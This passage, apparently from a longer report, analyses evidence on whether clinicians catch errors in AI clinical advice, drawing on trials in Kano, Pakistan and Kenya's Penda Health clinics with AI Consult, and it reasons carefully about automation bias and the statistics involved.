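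Reporting duties, the remedy that has advanced furthest, would put the initial cost on vendors, who could pass it on in their prices. A federal rule issued in 2024 required vendors of certified records software to give users information for evaluating AI tools, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. President Trump then rescinded the previous administration's executive order on AI, which halted other transparency requirements. Disclosed figures can also mislead. Hospitals that relied on Epic's figures for its first sepsis model would have expected much better performance than they got. It would be more useful to require vendors to publish results for every test site, including the worst, with the number of missed cases and false alarms at each threshold. Nong and colleagues note that federal regulation does not cover models that hospitals build themselves, so those would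 need separate rules.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes reviewing AI errors after they occur by adapting the meetings in which surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. Staff would save the AI's input and output, the software version and the clinical context. A panel would then work out what triggered the failure, how the tool and its users created the risk, and how care suffered. The panel would also put a named person in charge of the fix. In one example, an AI tool suggests an antibiotic that dangerously strengthens the effect of a patient's blood thinner, and the remedy is an automatic interaction check with review by a pharmacist.

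This is still a proposal. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications across five illustrative cases, but their initials match those of two of the paper's four authors, so the agreement is weak evidence that other hospitals would reach the same conclusions. The hospital would need staff time for a panel with clinical, technical and safety expertise. Small hospitals lack that expertise, but several could share one panel.

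Review also depends on somebody noticing the failure. A nurse who answers a false alarm can see the error, but when the model misses a sepsis case there is no alert, and staff may never suspect the software. A panel could address this by examining every sepsis death for which the model issued no alert. A small hospital would have few enough of these deaths for the panel to read each chart in full.

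## Whether front-line clinicians reject bad AI advice

A clinic with too few patients to test an AI model depends on the nurse or doctor who reads the model's advice to reject any that is wrong. Researchers can measure how well clinicians do this by comparing their decisions before and after they see the advice, or by planting errors in it. Two recent experiments, one in Nigeria and one in Pakistan, each used a different one of these methods, and in both the clinicians failed to reject a good deal of bad advice.

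### Two clinics in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers hold a three-year diploma, and in rural public clinics they may be the main provider of care. A worker interviewed and examined a patient, then wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. An LLM immediately commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it.

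A physician at the clinic examined the patient from scratch and provided the actual care, so neither of the worker's plans was used for treatment. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician rated the two plans without being told which one had followed the LLM's feedback. The researchers also offered extra laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms.

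The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. Because of a software fault, physicians in the first few weeks always saw the unassisted plan first, so the researchers used only the 491 later visits for the blind ratings. The blinding was decent but imperfect. Physicians who guessed which plan was assisted were right 58 percent of the time, and adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

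After getting the LLM's feedback, the health workers changed the tests in 33 percent of their notes, the diagnosis in 41 percent and the prescriptions in 54 percent. In 95 percent of visits they said the LLM had helped them provide better care, and in only 0.5 percent they reported that it had made a mistake. Having to fill in an explanation may have discouraged them from reporting mistakes, however. At the end of the study, 10 of the 18 who answered a question about errors agreed that the LLM sometimes made them.

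The AI made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each one against the plan of the physician who saw the same patient. About 53 percent would have moved the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35 percent would have moved it further away, and the direction of the rest was unclear. The workers followed 34 percent of all recommendations. Dividing the study's averages gives the share of each kind that they followed.

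| Recommendation about | Followed, if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

The workers rejected about two thirds of the recommendations that pointed away from the physician's plan, but they also rejected 63 percent of those that pointed towards it. Overall, their choices were only slightly better than chance.

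The total combines kinds of advice that the workers treated differently, though. They showed some judgment about drugs, and more about what to tell the patient, but almost none about tests. Tests may be the hardest advice for them to refuse, because an unnecessary test seems harmless and the reason to skip it often depends on probabilities. The low figures for history and examination are less informative, because a worker who asked the patient another question and learned nothing new might not have recorded it in the note.

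Poor information explains only a little of this. The researchers took the workers' plans, replaced the notes on symptoms and examination with the physician's, and generated the feedback again. The recommendations about tests improved somewhat. But the LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's, so even with better notes, health workers would have had almost as much advice to filter out.

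### Two verdicts on the same plans

The on-site physicians found at least one error in 64 percent of the original plans, and around 40 percent lacked a diagnosis that needed treatment. After the LLM's feedback, the share of plans with an error was 0.9 percentage points lower, plus or minus about 3 points. Slightly fewer plans lacked a necessary drug or instruction, but the number of useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. In about half of the visits, the physician thought the original and revised plans would do the patient the same amount of harm.

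These physicians are an imperfect standard for comparison. Laboratory tests found one of the three conditions in a number of patients, and the table shows how many of those patients each clinician had planned to test.

| Condition | Patients who tested positive | Health worker, before feedback | Health worker, after feedback | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
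| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The physicians missed 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia, as many as the health workers missed on their own. The workers found more of the malaria cases, mainly because they wanted to test more than half of all patients, while the physicians tested about a quarter. So a recommendation that moved a plan away from the physician's was sometimes right. But the laboratory results offer little support for the LLM. It led the workers to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and one of each came back positive.

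The single malaria case that the workers lost after the feedback shows how a reviewer can turn sound advice into an error. The LLM's advice was to start treatment only after a positive malaria test, but the worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

Three academic doctors from Kano's university and teaching hospital saw much more benefit. They had four years of postgraduate training but had not met the patients. Two of them reviewed each of 59 visits, using the physician's notes and the test results. The researchers had picked visits where the on-site physician saw serious potential harm in the original plan or a large change after the feedback.

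| Effect of the feedback in the 59 visits, in percentage points | Academic doctors | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans that could cause short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans that could cause long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| How much more often the assisted plan was rated the less harmful one | +25.4 | −7.1 |

All four of the academics' figures are statistically significant, while none of the on-site physicians' are. But with only 59 patients, the on-site figures are very imprecise, and the gap between the two groups on long-term harm is small. The larger blinded sample is better evidence that the on-site physicians saw little benefit. The academics never reviewed that sample, so nobody knows whether ordinary cases would have impressed them as much.

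Much of the disagreement seems to be about high blood pressure. The LLM got workers to do more for patients who had it, and the academics valued this more than the on-site physicians did. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks. Or the physicians, having talked to the patients, may have doubted that someone who came in about a sore leg would keep taking blood pressure tablets. The clinics had told the LLM to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart trouble. Yet Abaluck and colleagues print a sample response about a patient with a joint problem, and its first recommendation is to recheck and manage her blood pressure. That was reasonable, since the worker had prescribed a painkiller that can raise it. But it means the academics probably rated the LLM higher for something the clinics had asked it to play down.

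### What a reader of records can miss

Most evaluations of medical AI rely on reviewers who, like the academic doctors, read notes, because this takes less work than examining every patient twice. Abaluck and colleagues could find only two earlier trials of LLM support in working clinics, one of them in Kenya, and both judged the quality of care this way. A reviewer can see whether a plan fits the note, but if the health worker never asked about a symptom, the plan may fit the note and still be wrong for the patient.

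An LLM is well placed to improve the fit because it comments on the note and the worker edits the note in response. The edited note tends to be more complete and consistent, whether or not anyone has understood the patient better. The workers said the LLM improved their documentation in 95 percent of visits.

This explanation is plausible but doesn't account for everything in the Kano results. The academics had the physician's record and the laboratory results as well as the workers' notes. And when the researchers used GPT-5, which had no contact with the patients either, to judge harm in the larger sample, its ratings showed no significant improvement. GPT-5 also rated 96 percent of the original plans as capable of causing short-term harm, compared with 52 percent for the physicians, so its ratings may have been too severe to show modest gains. Judgments of harm vary a lot from one judge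 to another. On short-term harm, the on-site physicians and the academics agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance.

A favourable review of records is weak evidence that patients are better off, particularly if the tool also helps to write the records. An evaluator who cannot afford a second examination for every patient could pay for one in a random sample of visits, or run a laboratory test that the clinician did not order, and check whether the readers of the notes reach the same verdict. A clinic that finds a large gap between the two would know not to trust record review. This matters most for small clinics, which will seldom have an academic panel or a second physician and are likely to adopt a tool based on someone else's review.

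### Planted errors in Pakistan

The Kano study has no agreed list of wrong recommendations. It only records where recommendations differed from those of a physician, who was sometimes mistaken. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the errors themselves. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources.

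Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
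|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, where the physicians with flawed advice got the first diagnosis right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the other group. They evidently rejected a fair amount of the bad advice, but they still went wrong in nearly four out of ten of those cases, even though the course had taught them to expect errors.

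The clinicians were also free to ignore the LLM. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent in both groups consulted it. If the errors didn't affect the rest, they must have hurt the performance of those who read the LLM's advice by more than the group averages suggest.

The trial had no group without AI, which limits what it can show about automation bias. The physicians with error-free advice had correct answers in front of them, so part of the difference between the groups comes from that help rather than from harm to the physicians who were given errors. A doctor who rightly ignored a wrong recommendation would still have scored below a colleague who copied a right one. Every participant had also taken the training course, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped, and untrained physicians might have done far worse. But it does show that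 20 hours of training were not enough to make physicians reliable at catching errors. With 22 physicians in each group, the trial was also too small to provide much evidence on whether senior doctors did better than junior ones.

Other research makes it unlikely that a lack of help explains the whole gap. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgment by 26 percent. It also describes a measure that better isolates the effect of wrong advice by recording the clinician's own answer first and counting how often the advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. Using this measure on the same six cases would have separated the physicians who were misled from those who never knew the answer.

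The bias may not have much to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and others, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. Inaccurate advice from a colleague might therefore do similar damage, although a colleague would reach fewer patients than an AI could.

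### Nudges and the order of advice

If a course is not enough, the software might prompt doctors to be more careful. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial that started in January 2026, tests two such prompts in combination on physicians who use ChatGPT-5.1. One gives physicians a realistic reference point for how often the model is right before they start. The other attaches a colour-coded confidence signal to each case. The registry entry lists the trial as recruiting, with a planned enrolment of 50.

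A reminder of the model's overall accuracy doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it could make doctors more suspicious of all of them, including the good ones. A colour showing the model's confidence can direct attention to particular cases, but only if that confidence tends to be low when the model is mistaken. A confident error would come with a reassuring colour and might be even harder to reject. Because the trial combines the two prompts, researchers could not tell from a positive result which one had worked. They would also need to count how often the physicians rejected correct advice.

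One option is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Some saw the AI's suggestion first, and others answered first. When the AI's suggestion came first with an explanation written by an LLM, the share of physicians who were right only where the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that forcing users to give their own hypothesis first might be more effective.

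The evidence that answering first helps is a bit weaker than it sounds. The order made no difference to accuracy at the end of the experiment, after both groups had seen the same information. The health workers in Kano wrote a complete plan before they saw any feedback, yet they accepted a third of the recommendations that moved it away from the physician's plan. Answering first gives a clinician something to compare the advice with, but whether that helps depends on how good the first answer was.

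### Are experts better at rejecting errors?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment that compared novice and expert radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
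|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was correct, so an evaluation that used only correct suggestions would have shown little difference between them. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong in more than half of these cases. These percentages are not a reliable guide to ordinary practice, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate and the readers had been primed to trust them, but the difference between the groups is harder to dismiss.

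Xu and colleagues report a more hopeful result for doctors. The primary care physicians they tested lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong, although their task was harder than the public's. The study also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Their accuracy dropped by 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong and an LLM explained its answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, written for the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, describes expertise as a firewall.

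That conclusion is probably too strong. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5 percent of cases, because they had to name the disease from a photograph alone. Bad AI advice could therefore lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points, while the public started at 70 percent and could drop much more.

To compare groups on the same task, the researchers gave the physicians' cases to 320 medical students. They labelled anyone who misdiagnosed every case the AI got wrong "deferential". The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, with a margin of error of 6 points. But a student who ignored the AI and didn't recognise the diseases in those cases would also count as deferential, so the students may have trusted the AI more or known less dermatology.

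Experts also seem to be better at choosing which AI advice to reject. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI's answer, which differed from theirs in 499 assessments. Professors accepted the AI's answer in 66 percent of their disagreements with it, senior trainees in 84 percent and junior trainees in 80 percent. When they rejected it, professors ended up with the right diagnosis 42 percent of the time, senior trainees 47 percent and junior trainees 17 percent (8 of 48 cases).

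This AI performed well, and even the professors were wrong in most of the cases where they overruled it. Across all 1,300 assessments, AI support corrected 384 errors and introduced 46. Telling those doctors to be more sceptical could easily have made their assessments less accurate. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) found the same kind of mistake among examiners looking for early cancer in the gullet. In 16 percent of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first judgment even though the AI agreed with it.

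Expertise may also fail to transfer to an unfamiliar problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) invented a disease and a drug and asked physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, and the physicians could have discovered this because they learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

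In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for everybody. The 105 physicians gave it to 89 percent of the patients with the favourable label and 56 percent of the others, so many patients missed out on a useful treatment. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero for both groups. Another 118 physicians still rated it at 68 out of 100 for patients with the favourable label and 47 for the others. Members of the public had behaved in much the same way in an earlier version. The physicians had no relevant medical knowledge to use, only the results in front of them, and most failed to use those results. They also had no particular reason to suspect the labels, as Vinas and colleagues point out, and might have been more careful with a system described as experimental.

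These results are consistent with each other if expertise helps mainly when clinicians can use it to reach their own answer independently of the AI. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms can see that a suggestion about one is wrong, but may be no better than a newly qualified nurse at checking a new risk score for a rare disease.

### Those who gain most from good advice

The clinicians who are worst at catching bad AI advice often benefit most from good advice. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) found that LLM support raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60 to 85 percent among non-specialists but did not significantly improve the decisions of expert specialists. In *Bridging the experience gap* (2026), junior anaesthetists scored 71 out of 100 for safety on their own and 90 with an LLM, close to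 the 94 that senior colleagues scored without one. Making weakly staffed clinics go without AI until their staff can check it properly would therefore be a mistake.

Whether they come out ahead depends on how often the AI is right. In the skin cancer task, an LLM's explanation raised the public's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the average change is

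13.4p − 21.1(1 − p).

The gain is positive when p is above about 61 percent. In the experiment p was 83 percent, which gives a gain of 7.7 points, the same gain Xu and colleagues measured. The formula assumes that people would react to the advice the same way if the AI were better or worse, but they might learn to trust it less if it were often wrong.

An AI with a fairly high error rate can improve the average decision of people who are unable to check it. The remaining errors, however, are the AI's own, and they will tend to recur wherever people use the same tool on similar cases and find its mistakes convincing. A clinic could make fewer mistakes overall and still become much worse at noticing the ones it makes.

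### From clinicians to institutions

People in an experiment know that they are being watched and that no patient will suffer. The health workers in Kano had been told to treat the feedback as potentially flawed, which should have made them more careful than usual, but the lack of real consequences may have made them less careful. Evidence from ordinary care is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in live care, found that the notes of physicians who had received an LLM's assessment were indistinguishable from those of physicians who had not, which suggests that they were not copying it wholesale. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would not reveal a physician who accepted one wrong suggestion in fifty, and it also relies on written records.

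The trials in Kano and Pakistan suggest that clinicians do not dependably filter out bad AI advice. Health workers with modest training accepted unhelpful recommendations nearly as often as helpful ones, and fully qualified doctors who had taken a course on AI were still much less accurate when the advice contained planted errors. These results partly support the claim that errors concentrate where review is weak, since review by a single clinician does appear to let errors through. They provide little evidence on whether more errors get through at weaker institutions, because neither trial compared a weak institution with a strong one, and the two trials can't be compared with each other because their tasks, advice and scoring all differed.

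It is unclear which shortages matter most, though the evidence is strongest for a shortage of expertise. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias. Neither trial varied the tools or the authority that clinicians had.

An institution can also make up for a weak individual reviewer. In 77 percent of the Kano visits, the health worker would normally have referred the patient to a physician, and the community clinic has one available by video or phone at all times. If a worker there accepted a bad recommendation, a physician would often have seen it before it reached the patient. At a rural outpost, the same worker with the same LLM might have nobody to refer to that day, so far more errors could go undetected even if the worker caught the same share of them.

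To measure what difference a physician on call makes, researchers could plant the same errors in AI advice to health workers of the same grade, at clinics with and without one. Actors could play the patients so that nobody is harmed. The researchers would count the errors left in the final treatment plan after everyone who would normally see it had seen it. This would cost more than another set of written cases for doctors, but it would measure the clinic's review as well as the clinician's.

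## AI decision support in Kenyan primary care clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an LLM tool called AI Consult to check clinical officers' notes for errors. This reverses the arrangement in most of the cases so far, in which institutions relied on people to catch an AI's errors. Clinical officers train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own, so without the tool many patients' treatment would get no second check. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of physicians in sub-Saharan Africa at about 0.3 per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

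Penda's clinics provide the best evidence so far that AI can help check for errors where expertise is scarce. Physicians who reviewed the notes found fewer mistakes when clinical officers had the AI tool, but a randomised trial did not show that patients did better.

### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the decision support tool. When a clinical officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the records system sends the notes so far and a summary of local guidelines to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before going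 on, but can do so without changing the plan.

*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The tool would not have helped if nobody had recorded the boy's heart rate, or if Njeri had not known what to listen for.

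Clinical officers had to click a button to get advice from an earlier version of the tool. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of this version rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits over eight months in 2024, mainly for difficult or unclear cases. Because a tool used only on request does little to catch mistakes that nobody suspects, Penda made the new version run automatically from January 2025.

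### Fewer errors in the notes

Between late January and mid-April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors the panel found in the AI group, with 95 percent intervals.

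| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

Based on Korom and colleagues' figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits from March onward, and treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 percent. Treatment errors were a broad category that included poor follow-up instructions, but by the physicians' standard, about half of the visits with AI still had one.

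In the first month, clinical officers often did not act on the alerts. Penda also ran AI Consult silently for the officers without access, so it could compare the two groups. At the start, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others and told officers how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. It also taught them to type their notes during the visit, because some patients had already collected their medicines by the time an alert appeared. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20 percent in the AI group and stayed at 40 percent in the group without access.

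This coaching probably mattered a lot, but Penda was also fixing the software. In the first month, responses had been slow and red alerts did not appear reliably. The study cannot separate the effect of coaching from the effect of faster and more visible alerts, and the intervals for the two periods overlap.

Some evidence suggests that clinical officers learned from the tool. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response included a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent in the AI group but hardly changed in the other group. By contrast, researchers reported that doctors using AI in colonoscopy lost skill. However, the clinical officers may also have learned to word their notes in ways that avoided alerts.

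Reviews of notes can overstate the benefit of AI. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues found that academic doctors reading records saw more benefit than physicians who had examined the patients. At Penda, the largest improvement was in history-taking, and officers with AI wrote longer notes. Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the visits. Its ratings showed 22 percent fewer treatment errors with AI, compared with 13 percent fewer in the physicians' ratings. An LLM may rate the AI-assisted visits especially well because the tool improves notes by an LLM's standards. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

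Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached fewer than 40 percent of them. Of those it reached, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the non-AI group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The randomised trial

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a case as a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group the patient was in.

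Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). The raw odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure in the two groups, is

(102 / 4,591) ÷ (94 / 4,560) = 1.08.

A ratio above 1 means more failures with AI. But when the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the ratio became 0.77 (95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the best estimate was now fewer failures with AI.

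The likely reason is that the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, officers with AI saw 329 of the analyzed patients and officers without it saw 24. The corresponding numbers were 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 1,088 and 401 at Zimmerman. If failures are more common at the clinics where officers with AI saw most of the patients, the raw rates will make AI look worse than it is. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result.

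| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 84 of 3,500 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 96 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

AI lowers the failure rate by a fifth at each clinic, but the combined rate is a fifth higher with AI because most patients treated with AI went to clinic B, where failures are more common. Adjusting for the clinic largely removes this distortion by comparing patients at the same place. Adjusting for the officer also keeps a few busy officers with unusual results from dominating the comparison.

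Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal or publish failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is an inference. It fits their estimates, which favour AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. But their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The adjustment is also large. If 0.77 is right, about 2.8 percent of patients in the AI group would have had a treatment failure without AI, compared with the 2.0 percent observed in the other group. Adjusting for clinics and clinicians is sensible in a trial like this, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment deserves more caution than one visible in the raw counts.

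Even the adjusted result is consistent with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 to 1 percent. That was optimistic for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13 percent, since many errors do no harm within two weeks. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial provides little evidence on whether there is a small one.

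The comparison group may also have performed better than clinical officers who had never used such a tool. Penda had offered the earlier version to its staff since February 2024, and some officers in the comparison group had probably used the new one during the first study. If they learned from it, the trial would understate the benefit of introducing AI Consult.

The notes improved. When physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But the researchers found no clear improvement in several measures they could count. Among patients with a high fever, 76 percent got antibiotics with AI and 79 percent without it. Officers with AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure, and malnutrition in children showed no clear change. Some of these groups were small, but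 the results suggest the notes may have improved more than the care.

A more favourable explanation is that primary care offers few chances to change a patient's outcome. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions get better by themselves. The model was also cheap to run, at 4 cents per patient excluding staff, maintenance and other costs, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI.

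The trial found no pattern suggesting that the tool caused harm. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths during the trial to AI Consult. In the main comparison, 14 patients with AI and 17 without it died or went to hospital. With so few cases, the trial could not rule out rare harms or even a substantial increase in serious ones.

### How clinical officers responded to red alerts

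The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts and compared them with what the clinical officers did. It judged 4.2 percent of the pieces of advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate, definitely or mostly | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
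| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers rejected unsafe advice almost twice as often as safe advice, so they showed some judgment. But they at least partly followed 25 of the 42 unsafe recommendations, about 60 percent, which made them an unreliable check on a tool whose advice is usually good but sometimes unsafe.

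The officers rejected 206 safe recommendations outright, eight times the number of unsafe ones that they followed fully or partly. The panel considered 71.6 percent of all the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified. Of these 716 decisions, 487 were to follow the advice only partly, 214 were to reject it, and 15 were to follow it fully. Automation bias can explain some of the mistakes, but most came from relying on the advice too little.

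The 71.6 percent figure may be too harsh. The panel approved 92 percent of decisions to follow the advice fully, but only 15 percent of those to follow it partly and 8 percent of those to reject it. Officers may sometimes have had good reasons they did not write down, such as a patient who could not afford a test, and following part of a recommendation can also be sensible.

Research on the earlier version reflects less well on the officers' judgment. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found harmful advice in 115. Officers at least partly adopted it in 67 of those visits, or 58 percent, compared with 22 percent for beneficial advice. But the two rates are hard to compare. When the researchers re-examined the cases that reviewers had considered most serious, they found the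 model had mostly failed to correct a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer can "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, whereas adopting good advice usually means changing the plan.

Korom and colleagues describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died during the first month of their study. AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending that the officer reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen, but nobody knows whether the officer saw them. A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing an officer who had no access to the tool, which had silently flagged the need for closer examination. These cases show that AI Consult could flag dangers that officers missed, but not that either patient would have survived.

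A review of red alerts also leaves out the mistakes that AI Consult did not flag. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 34 percent of visits where the tool's last signal about treatment was green, compared with 68 percent where it was red. For tests, errors were about as common with a green signal (31 percent) as with a red one (29 percent). So a green tick is fairly weak evidence that the treatment is right, and no evidence that the officer chose the right tests. Officers who trust it too much may stop looking for problems. Penda could test this on visits that AI Consult first marked green, by comparing the errors of officers who saw the tick with those of officers for whom the tool ran silently.

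### Clinics without Penda's resources

Penda had unusually good conditions for introducing AI. It has used electronic records since 2017. Its earlier automatic reminders and other efforts to improve quality had raised adherence to guidelines from 40 to over 90 percent. Its clinics have laboratories and pharmacies, and managers audit the care. A rural public clinic with paper records would have no typed notes for AI Consult to check.

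Agweyu and colleagues suggest that less digitised or poorer clinics might benefit more because they have more room to improve. That is plausible, but such clinics may also find it harder to act on the advice if they lack oxygen, blood tests or specialists. AI Consult adds expertise but relies on the clinic for most of the tools and information.

Using AI can also lengthen visits. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without it. The trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may be avoidable. But Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, and even two more minutes for each would be hard to find.

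The first month at Penda may be the best available guide to what happens when a clinic simply installs the software. Even with good records and engineers on hand, diagnostic and treatment errors did not clearly fall. A clinic that bought the repaired version would avoid some early faults, but it would still need someone to coach staff and notice when they ignored the alerts.

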